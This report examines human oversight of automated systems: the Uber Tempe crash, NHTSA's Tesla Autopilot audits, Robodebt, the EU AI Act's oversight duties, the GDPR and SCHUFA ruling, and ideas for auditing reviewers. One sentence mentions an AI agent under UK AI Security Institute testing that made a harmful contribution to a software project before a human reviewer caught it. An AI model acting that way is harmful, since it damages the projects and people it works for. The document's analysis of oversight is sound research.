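On 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but alerted the operator only 0.2 seconds before.

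| Seconds before impact | Car | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle | Has just looked down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "unknown object" and "bicycle" | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Plans to steer around an unknown object | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency but holds back the brakes for one second | Looking down |
| About 1 | Still holding back the brakes | Looks up |
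| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Starts to steer |

The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph. The software never classified her as a pedestrian, and its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was moving into the car's path.

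The operator had already looked up when the alert sounded, so the alert probably made no difference. The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start braking.

### Separating the causes

Most of the failure categories that Chiodo and colleagues list appear in this crash. The human cause is the easiest to identify. Records from a streaming service show that the operator's account was playing a television show throughout the trip. The operator looked down towards the phone for 34% of the time the car was moving. The NTSB concluded that neither fatigue nor drugs had impaired the operator.

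The interface made this distraction more dangerous. Uber had programmed the one-second pause in braking because it worried about false alarms. The pause was also the operator's chance to take over, but the car did not signal that the pause had begun. When the pause ended, the software still did not brake hard, because Uber allowed hard braking only to prevent a crash, not to make one less severe.

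The workflow also left too much to one person. Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events on a laptop. It then gave both jobs to a single operator with a tablet. The tablet made recording simpler, but the operator still had to look away from the road to use it. Other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two people (Fortune, 2019). The operator in Tempe had completed the same route 73 times in self-driving mode, and attention tends to wander during such repetitive work.

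Some of the most important causes were Uber's decisions. The car, a Volvo, had its own system for warning drivers and braking for pedestrians. Uber switched this off in self-driving mode because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movements. Its system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact. Even if the driver had done nothing, automatic braking would have prevented the collision in 17 versions and cut the speed to less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed perfect sensors and had an interest in a good result, but when a British research organisation recreated the crash on a closed course, the car also avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

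Uber had cameras facing its operators but rarely reviewed the recordings. In the eleven months before March 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking its ban on phones, then retrained nine and dismissed nine. Managers should have seen from these cases that the problem was wider than one careless employee, but they still checked recordings mainly after someone reported a violation. The company had no safety department, and its head of operations also served as safety manager.

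Investigators cannot assign each of these causes a percentage of the responsibility. An attentive operator would probably have prevented the crash, and Volvo's automatic braking might have too. Restoring the automatic braking is a better remedy than replacing the operator, because it would also protect pedestrians from the next distracted operator.

### The moral crumple zone

NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's weak risk assessment, poor supervision of operators and lack of measures against inattention as contributing factors. NTSB does not assign legal blame. Arizona prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

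A person in what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone" takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Chiodo and colleagues point out that a faulty system may then stay in use.

The Uber operator fits this description only partly. The operator chose to watch television, which broke a clear rule, and looking at the road would probably have prevented the crash. But the operator did not choose to work alone, disable Volvo's brakes or delay the alert.

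After any accident, it is useful to ask whether another competent person in the same job would probably have failed too. If so, punishing one person will not make the system much safer. At Uber, 18 operators were caught with phones, which suggests that others in the job would probably have failed too.

### How the US regulator audited Tesla's Autopilot

Tesla's Autopilot steers a car within its lane and keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead, but the driver must supervise it constantly. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, reviewed 956 crashes up to August 2023 in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. The review was in effect a post-deployment audit, although it began only after Teslas had hit emergency vehicles and crews at the roadside. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) excludes 489 of the crashes, for instance because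 another driver was at fault or data was lacking. It sorts the other 467 into three types: collisions with something in the car's path, loss of grip on slippery roads, and crashes after the driver accidentally switched off the automatic steering.

The collisions provide the clearest evidence about supervision. According to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), in 109 collisions investigators could work out how long the hazard had been visible. It had been visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them, including 19 with ten seconds or more. Among 135 crashes with data on the driver's response, 82% of drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all. In many of these crashes, the driver had enough time to react but was not paying attention.

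These drivers had still passed Tesla's attention checks, so the checks did not reliably show whether a driver was ready to take over. NHTSA called Tesla an industry outlier because it combined weak checks with a system that did much of the driving.

The controls also discouraged drivers from staying involved in the driving. If a driver adjusted the steering, Autopilot resisted and then switched off its steering, whereas rival systems paused and resumed by themselves. Sometimes drivers seem not to have noticed that they had switched off Autopilot's steering, because the cruise control kept the car moving. Of the 55 such crashes that investigators studied in detail, 43 happened less than five seconds after the driver overrode the steering.

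NHTSA identified at least 13 fatal Tesla crashes in which "foreseeable driver misuse" had apparently played a role. By calling the misuse foreseeable, the regulator made Tesla responsible for preventing it. This is a good way to avoid a moral crumple zone without treating the drivers as blameless.

The review cannot show whether Autopilot made driving more dangerous overall. Tesla mostly received automatic data from crashes in which airbags or similar devices deployed, and airbags deploy in only 18% of crashes reported to police. NHTSA therefore did not rely on a simple comparison of crash rates. Its evidence supports the narrower conclusion that Tesla's checks did not keep drivers attentive enough to prevent many avoidable crashes.

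### The recall and the inquiry into its effects

In December 2023, Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars to update their software. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists the changes. Tesla enlarged the warnings on two models and made attention checks stricter just after a driver switched on Autopilot and near traffic controls off the highway. Drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings could lose Autopilot for a week. Tesla also offered a setting that made it more obvious when a driver had accidentally cancelled the steering.

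On 25 April 2024, the regulator closed its investigation and opened another into whether the recall had worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 crashes in updated cars. They were divided among the three types in almost the same proportions as before:

| Crash type | Before the recall | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Hit something in the car's path | 211 (45%) | 9 (45%) |
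| Lost grip on a slippery road | 145 (31%) | 6 (30%) |
| Driver accidentally cancelled the steering | 111 (24%) | 5 (25%) |

The similarity does not prove that the update failed, since an update that halved every type of crash would leave the same proportions. To find out whether crashes became less frequent, NHTSA asked Tesla for the miles driven with Autopilot before and after the update.

Other evidence was less favourable to Tesla. When NHTSA tested cars with the cabin camera covered, it found no difference in when the warnings began. The new steering setting was off by default in cars already on the road, and drivers could change it while driving. In Fortune (2024), Phil Koopman, who researches automated-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, accused Tesla of attempting "the least possible remedy".

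According to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), 2,007,492 of the recalled cars, or 98.8%, had the update by January 2026. That is an excellent completion rate, but it doesn't measure whether drivers now watch the road.

A separate NHTSA inquiry examines whether Tesla's more advanced system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), recognises poor visibility and warns the driver. FSD also requires supervision, and NHTSA notes that it relies entirely on cameras to detect what is ahead. E&E News' *NHTSA expands probe of Tesla’s ‘full self-driving’ mode* reports nine incidents, including one death. In March 2026 NHTSA moved the inquiry to a stage that typically precedes a potential recall and extended it to about 3.2 million cars, according to CNA's *US regulator ends probe into Tesla's 'actually smart summon' feature*.

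Fatal crashes have continued, but a report that Autopilot or FSD was on does not show that it caused the crash. After a Tesla killed a woman in her home, federal investigators found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down (Associated Press, *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash*, 2026). In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported further deaths, but the federal records were redacted, which makes it harder for the public to learn what went wrong.

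### Robodebt

Weak human checks can also do great harm in an office. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, used simple software to look for people who had been overpaid welfare benefits. The software compared the income recipients had reported each fortnight with annual figures from the tax office. If the figures did not match and the recipient did not supply proof, the system could spread the annual income evenly over the year and calculate a debt.

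Suppose a student earned A$26,000 in six months of work, then claimed benefits for six months while earning nothing. Averaging that income over the year makes it look as though the student earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including the fortnights in which they truthfully reported no income.

Staff had previously investigated such mismatches, for instance by asking employers for pay records. The 2023 report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found that the scheme removed much of this checking and left people to disprove debts they might not owe.

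The inquiry also found that the government had failed to act on warnings. In 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers in the social services department had advised that averaging might not be lawful. Tribunal members later ruled in individual cases that averaging did not prove a debt. The government did not appeal these rulings, but it kept using the method for other people. In 2020 it agreed to refund about A$721 million.

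The tribunal members reviewed the cases before them effectively, but they had no power to correct the method, so their decisions did not help people who never appealed. An organisation therefore needs someone who can stop a process when several successful appeals reveal the same mistake.

### What investigations find and what they miss

Investigations can reveal weaknesses that don't show up in crash statistics. In the 18 months before the Tempe crash, Uber's test cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents in self-driving mode. Another vehicle had hit the test car in 33 of them, and the test car had hit something in only two. A manager looking at those figures would have had little reason to worry about the operators. The recordings from inside the cars and the decision to remove the second person were much better warnings, but someone had to consider them together.

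The main weakness of investigations is that they start with failures. A Tesla driver who looks up and brakes in time does not appear in a crash file, so the 82% who braked late or not at all are not a representative sample of Autopilot users. Investigators also know the outcome, which can make a warning look clearer than it did at the time.

Human review sometimes works. In July 2026, an AI agent that the UK AI Security Institute was testing made a harmful contribution to a software project, and a human reviewer caught it. A single case, whether this one or the Uber crash, cannot show how often human supervision succeeds or fails. But a collection of investigations will make human review look worse than it is, because successes like this rarely lead to a public report.

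Organisations can reduce this bias by recording near misses. Uber's tablet could have provided such a record, because it prompted operators who took control to mark whether the situation had been potentially hazardous. NHTSA asked Tesla for the number of attention warnings and Autopilot suspensions as well as crashes. These figures also need careful interpretation, since more warnings could mean either less attentive drivers or stricter checks.

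### Warning time

A warning is useful only if it comes early enough for the person to notice it, decide what to do and act, and for the action to take effect. Police tests after the Uber crash imply that the car needed about 70 feet to stop from 44 mph, a distance it would cover in 1.1 seconds without braking. If a distracted operator takes 1.5 seconds to look up and brake, the warning has to sound at least 2.6 seconds before impact. Volvo's warning, at 2.5 seconds, would have come slightly too late for a full stop but early enough to cut the speed to less than 15 mph. Uber's warning came more than two seconds too late for a full stop.

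The same calculation applies to office work. If an insurer's software sends refusal letters after an hour unless a reviewer objects, but reviewers take three hours to reach a new case, they cannot stop a wrong refusal from going out.

Earlier warnings usually cause more false alarms. Uber's software kept changing its classification of the pedestrian for several seconds, so it could have alerted the operator whenever this happened with an object near the road. But if this happened 100 times per shift and only one case in 10,000 was dangerous, the operator would need to act on one alert every 100 shifts and would probably learn to ignore the alerts. It would be better for the car to slow down slightly when the classification keeps changing and save the alert for more serious cases.

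### Safe defaults

Designers should also decide what happens if the person does nothing. Uber's car kept going at almost full speed when its operator did not act, and Robodebt could record a debt against someone who did not respond. It would have been safer for the car to brake and for Robodebt to leave the debt unconfirmed until a member of staff had checked it. Requiring approval before a software change takes effect follows the same principle, since a reviewer who is busy or unsure can leave the change out.

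Stopping is not always safe, however. In 25 of Uber's 37 earlier incidents, another vehicle hit the test car from behind. A car that braked whenever it was unsure about an object might cause more such crashes. Uber later removed the one-second pause and let the car brake hard even when braking could not prevent a collision. It reported no increase in hard braking for false emergencies, but it was testing at no more than 25 mph at the time. A default that works at that speed would need new tests before use on a highway.

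### Attention monitoring

After the crash, Uber put a second person back in each car and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift. It also installed a camera that sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor. This corrected a weakness of the old cameras, which had recorded the operator's distraction without anyone acting on it.

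The NTSB considered these changes a good start, but its report does not measure how much they improved operators' ability to respond to hazards. Even a camera that tracks a driver's eyes cannot detect whether the driver is thinking about the road. Uber already used motorised dummies on a closed course to train operators to spot pedestrians. Using them in surprise tests after an hour or two of uneventful driving would show more directly whether the monitoring worked.

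## Legal duties and official audits of human oversight

Laws can require effective human review before harm occurs, and regulators and public auditors can check whether organisations provide it. The European Union's AI Act has some of the most detailed rules. Its duties fall mainly on providers, which develop systems and put them on the market, and deployers, which use them in their work. The rules on human oversight cover "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and border control, and AI that keeps products such as medical devices safe.

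### What the AI Act requires

Under Article 14, a provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. The provider must enable them to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret outputs, disregard or reverse them, and stop the system. The strictest rule concerns software that identifies people from a distance, for example by their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can exempt police and border authorities. Separate checks matter because second readers tend to copy a decision they can see.

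*Article 26*, in the AI Act Service Desk's official online edition, requires deployers to monitor the system and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If deployers have reason to think using the system as instructed creates a serious risk, they must tell the provider and the authorities and stop using it. Robodebt lacked an effective safeguard of this kind, so the scheme continued while tribunal members corrected individual debts.

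High-risk systems must record events automatically, and companies must keep the logs for at least six months. But the Act expressly requires only remote identification systems to log who verified the results. Six months can also be too short. One of Cigna's refusals was overturned seven months after the patient's test. A company that kept its logs for only the minimum period might have deleted them by then.

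Article 72 requires providers to collect data on how their systems perform in use and to check that they still meet the Act's requirements. Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents, such as a death, serious harm to someone's health or a breach of fundamental rights. Providers must normally report an incident within 15 days of learning of it, but within ten days if someone has died and two if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 73*). They must then investigate and take corrective action.

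Like accident files, these reports cannot show how often review works, because nobody has to report an error that a reviewer catches or that does no serious harm.

### When the duties start

Most of these duties do not apply yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed them through a law known as the Digital Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The rules for uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing will now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts will start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

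According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the high-risk rules will cover a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly. A company could launch a hiring tool in November 2027 and keep selling the same version for years without meeting Article 14. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design does not change.

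The duty to report incidents formally began on 2 August 2026, as scheduled. The European Commission published draft guidance and a reporting form beforehand. The duty's practical effect for now is unclear, because the rules that define a high-risk system do not apply until the later dates.

The Omnibus also weakened a duty that already applied to all AI systems. Organisations used to have to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of "AI literacy". They now have to take measures to support it, but don't have to guarantee any particular level. This change may matter little for human review, since doctors who had completed a 20-hour AI course still did worse when the AI gave them bad advice. Article 26 still requires competent reviewers for high-risk systems.

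Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. A company that follows an approved European standard can presume that it complies with the requirements the standard covers, so standards could settle what "effective" oversight means in practice. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting a standard that covers logging, transparency and human oversight. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that the new dates are fixed regardless of when the standards appear. If the standards are late again, companies will have to interpret the law themselves.

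Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and argues that the Omnibus mainly bought time. The point about buying time seems right for human oversight, because the Omnibus changed when the duties start but hardly clarified what they mean.

### Whether anyone has to measure reviewers

None of these articles explicitly requires anyone to measure how many errors reviewers catch. By contrast, Article 15 of the Act requires providers to state the accuracy of the AI itself in the instructions.

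| Article | Who | Main duty | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 and 19 | Provider | Build in logging and keep the logs | Whether logs must cover the reviewer's work |
| 14 | Provider | Make effective oversight possible | How to show that oversight is effective |
| 26 | Deployer | Assign competent reviewers and monitor the system | How to verify their competence |
| 72 | Provider | Check compliance while the system is in use | Whether to count reviewers' errors |
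| 73 | Provider | Report serious incidents | How often review fails without serious harm |

A regulator could still argue that the Act implies a duty to measure how well human oversight works. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier reason that because Article 14 requires effective oversight, someone has to assess whether the measures against automation bias work. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72* supports this view, since it requires providers to evaluate whether a system continues to meet requirements that include Article 14. Providers can hardly know whether people oversee a system effectively without finding out what those people miss.

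A provider could reply that Article 14 concerns the product's design, so the provider only has to show that the screen is clear and the override button works. The provider also depends on deployers for most of the data, and Article 26 does not explicitly require deployers to record reviewers' errors. Gan and Gan add that the Act does not specify how reviewers stay competent once AI does the routine work. Pilots and reactor operators, by contrast, must do a minimum amount of practice.

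The Commission could reduce this uncertainty in the guidance on monitoring plans that it must publish by 2 September 2027. The guidance will include a voluntary template. If the template had fields for reviewers' hit and false-alarm rates, providers would at least know that regulators considered these rates relevant.

The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns deployers that an organisation chart does not prove oversight. They need to name the reviewer and document that person's authority, what should trigger an intervention, who handles difficult cases, and what happens when the system behaves abnormally. These records would help an auditor, but they don't show whether the reviewer catches errors.

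### Legislating against automation bias

The AI Act appears to be the first EU law to name a cognitive bias, according to Laux and Ruschemeier. It requires providers to enable reviewers to be aware of automation bias, but deployers control many of its causes, including workload, training and whether reviewers are accountable for their decisions. A provider might also interpret the duty as requiring only a warning in the manual.

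Awareness of automation bias is probably the wrong target. Gan and Gan cite research which found that training and instructions had not prevented the bias, even among experts. A lighter workload might reduce it without making anyone more aware of it. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that deployers should also have to make reviewers aware of the bias, because it is hard to define "competence" under Article 26 without considering the bias, which Article 14 mentions. Their reading is plausible, but Article 26 does not mention automation bias.

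They also warn that providers could overcorrect. The Act mentions the tendency to trust an AI too much but not the tendency to trust it too little, so a provider might protect itself with a design that encourages people to reject outputs. This would harm deployers and the people affected. The cardiologists in the heart-valve study already rejected too many correct flags. A regulator that asked for both hit rates and false-alarm rates would notice the problem.

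Automation bias is also difficult to prove in court. A case usually concerns one decision or a few, and even a good reviewer makes mistakes. Suppose a careful reviewer misses 20% of errors and a weaker one misses 60%. The weaker reviewer is only three times as likely to miss any given error, so a single miss is weak evidence. Testing each reviewer on ten errors would give much better evidence, because the weaker one has a 63% chance of missing at least six and the careful one has a chance of less than 1%.

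Such a test would show that review was poor but not that automation bias was the reason, because the reviewer might lack the skill to recognise the errors. To tell the difference, an expert would have to test the same person on similar cases without the AI's answer.

Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts who examine reviewers' working conditions and records such as the time spent on each decision. That would probably work in extreme cases, such as Cigna's batch denials, but less well where reviewers took a plausible amount of time. Decisions about fairness are harder still, because the parties may disagree about which outputs were wrong.

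They suggest that technical standards refer to the latest research, perhaps through a checklist of causes and remedies. Testing each oversight arrangement might be best, but they doubt lawmakers would want to impose the cost on every high-risk system. That cost depends on how long each case takes to review. At a minute per case, a reviewer could complete a test with 100 errors and 100 correct outputs in less than three and a half hours, although preparing the cases would take longer. A similar test with 40-page reports would be far more expensive.

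### When a reviewed decision still counts as automated

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions, such as when the person has given explicit consent. The restriction does not apply if a human makes the decision, so companies have a strong incentive to describe their decisions as made by humans.

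The EU's Court of Justice limited this defence in its 2023 ruling on SCHUFA, the German credit-scoring firm. An applicant who had been refused a loan asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA gave only general information and argued that the lenders using its scores made the decisions. But the German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases. The Court of Justice ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. Otherwise applicants could not get an explanation, because the bank would not know how the score worked and SCHUFA would not have to explain it.

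Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a company can meet its duties under Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act and still be making what the GDPR treats as automated decisions. The Court looked at the whole lending process, not only at whether a bank employee had the power to disagree. This is a better test than formal authority, but it raises the question of how much reliance is too much.

High agreement between officers' decisions and the score does not alone settle whether officers use their own judgement, but a bank could test this by having them review copies of closed applications with and without the score. Suppose they refuse 90% of low-scoring applicants when they can see the score, but only 40% of similar applicants when they cannot. The score would then account for more than half of the refusals. If they refused 85% without seeing it, the bank would have much better evidence that they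 were using their own judgement. The Court did not require such an experiment or set a threshold.

### Meaningful human involvement in the UK

In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with new rules. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it. The rules permit more automated decisions than before but keep tighter limits on those that use sensitive data. People must still be able to contest significant automated decisions and obtain human intervention.

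The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data-protection regulator, had already explained in its AI guidance what makes human involvement meaningful. Reviewers must not routinely apply the AI's recommendation. They need the authority and competence to go against it, and they should consider other relevant factors besides the AI's output. The ICO also expects organisations to analyse how often reviewers accept or reject outputs, and why. If reviewers routinely agree with the AI and cannot show that they genuinely assessed the cases, their decisions may count as solely automated.

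This is more practical than the wording of the AI Act because it specifies the evidence organisations need. In its material on auditing AI, the ICO goes further and suggests "mystery shopping", in which an organisation supplies deliberately misleading data and checks whether the reviewer disagrees with the AI's answer. The ICO does not require these planted-error tests or set a minimum share of errors that reviewers should catch.

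### Human review as an exemption

Claiming that people review an AI's outputs can also exempt the system from some rules. Article 6(3) of the AI Act exempts certain systems that would otherwise be high-risk, including software that is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. The provider decides whether its own product qualifies. Laux and Ruschemeier object that people may rely too heavily on such software even if it is only meant to support them, and that the Act sets no standard for checking whether they do.

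The exemption does not apply to systems that profile people, and providers that claim it must document their assessment and register the system. National authorities can ask for the assessment, but it covers only what the provider intended, so they cannot learn from it how the customers' staff behave.

New York City's hiring-algorithm law, Local Law 144, has a similar weakness. It requires employers to commission an independent bias audit of certain automated tools and publish a summary. The city's rules limit the law to tools whose output replaces human judgement, overrules it or outweighs every other criterion. An employer that believes its recruiters give other factors as much weight as the tool's output may conclude that it needs no audit. When researchers checked 391 employers in 2024, they found published audits from only 18. They could not tell how many of the others were breaking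 the law, because employers decide for themselves whether their tools are covered.

### What official audits have found

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published an audit of how New York City enforced Local Law 144. The city department responsible had received only two complaints about hiring tools in two years. Most of the auditors' test calls about such tools to the city's helpline never reached the right place. The department had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

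The difference between one and 17 is a good argument for having a second body check the first. But the audit covered notices, published summaries and how complaints were handled. The law's bias audits compare how often a tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups, so even perfect enforcement wouldn't show whether recruiters notice a bad recommendation.

The US Department of Transportation's inspector general came closer to examining people's ability to take over. Its 2016 audit found that the Federal Aviation Administration could not determine how often pilots flew manually. Gan and Gan report that the audit also found the agency had no process to ensure that pilots trained to use and monitor automation kept up their manual flying skills. The audit did not measure those skills, but it showed that the regulator was relying on them as a safeguard without tracking whether pilots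 maintained them.

Official audits that count reviewers' errors seem to be much rarer. The covert tests at US airports are an exception, but those testers know what the screeners should find. An auditor of a welfare agency or bank would first have to establish which decisions were wrong. That takes more work, but a blind second review of a random sample of decisions would be feasible in many offices.

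### Should organisations prove that review works first?

The policy researcher Ben Green argues that laws requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and compared their assumptions with research on how people use algorithms. He concluded that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight the policies expect, and that the policies therefore make flawed systems look acceptable and let agencies and vendors shift blame to front-line staff.

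Green proposes reversing the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that the planned form of human oversight works. The public could then review the case, and the agency would need democratic approval to proceed.

Gaube and colleagues reasonably defend human oversight as a critical and perhaps final safeguard against risks that technical measures cannot eliminate. They accept that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, but they want to design and evaluate it better. When a software fault produced wrong scores in Allegheny County, child-protection workers resisted some of them. If the law had not left the decision to a person, nothing would have stopped those errors.

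The two positions are compatible in practice. Green's proposal lets agencies keep human review but requires them to stop assuming that it works. Its main difficulty is timing, because much of the best evidence comes from systems already in use. An agency could address this by testing reviewers before release, running the system on current cases without letting it affect decisions, and then seeking approval for a limited period with an audit at the end. It should also measure how well staff decide without the AI, because requiring proof only for the algorithm could protect an existing process that makes more mistakes.

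In the United States, states including Maryland, Kentucky, Texas and Montana are also building rules for government AI that include human review. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) calls for agencies to test whether staff can detect failures after repeated use of a system and to monitor over-reliance after deployment. In Spatola's research, people came to rely more on systems that gave direct answers, and then became worse at spotting even obvious errors.

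### Who should audit, and with what access

An organisation's own staff can audit human review most often and most cheaply, but they have an interest in good results. The TSA's screeners did better when local staff tested them than when a contractor did. The provider also has a conflict of interest, since it may prefer to blame reviewers for errors its software caused. An outside firm is more independent, but less so if the company it audits chooses the firm, the cases and what to publish.

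A sensible compromise is for the organisation to test reviewers regularly and for an outside auditor to repeat some of the tests without warning. Suppose a bank reports that its reviewers catch 90% of planted errors, but the auditor plants 50 and they catch only 35. If the bank's figure were right, a result that bad would happen less than once in a thousand audits, so the auditor could show that something was wrong without repeating the whole programme.

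The auditor needs the logs, the files as reviewers saw them, and the right to choose the sample. It should also be able to interview reviewers without their managers present. Eticas had none of this access when it examined VioGén.

The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, can order companies to provide access to their systems and keep relevant data. It can also inspect premises, question staff and appoint independent external auditors, according to the text published by artificialintelligenceact.eu. These powers mainly cover systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and systems built into very large online platforms or search engines. A bank that uses another company's credit-scoring tool would normally answer to national authorities.

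Providers of most high-risk systems outside regulated products assess their own compliance with Article 14 of the EU AI Act before sale, and only some biometric systems need an outside assessment. National bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain documents that the Act required companies to create. But if nobody had to measure the reviewers' performance, there may be no document about it. These bodies can also ask for technical tests of the AI system if the documents are insufficient, although the Act does not say that the tests can include the people who review it.

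Publishing audit results would let outsiders compare organisations without exposing individual reviewers or the people in the files. An agency could report each year how many cases its auditors checked, the hit and false-alarm rates, and what it changed as a result. It would have to keep some details secret, such as which errors it plants, but the overall rates would rarely help anyone evade review. Airport security is a harder case, because a published miss rate might encourage an attacker. Even there, the auditor should report to someone with the power to order changes.
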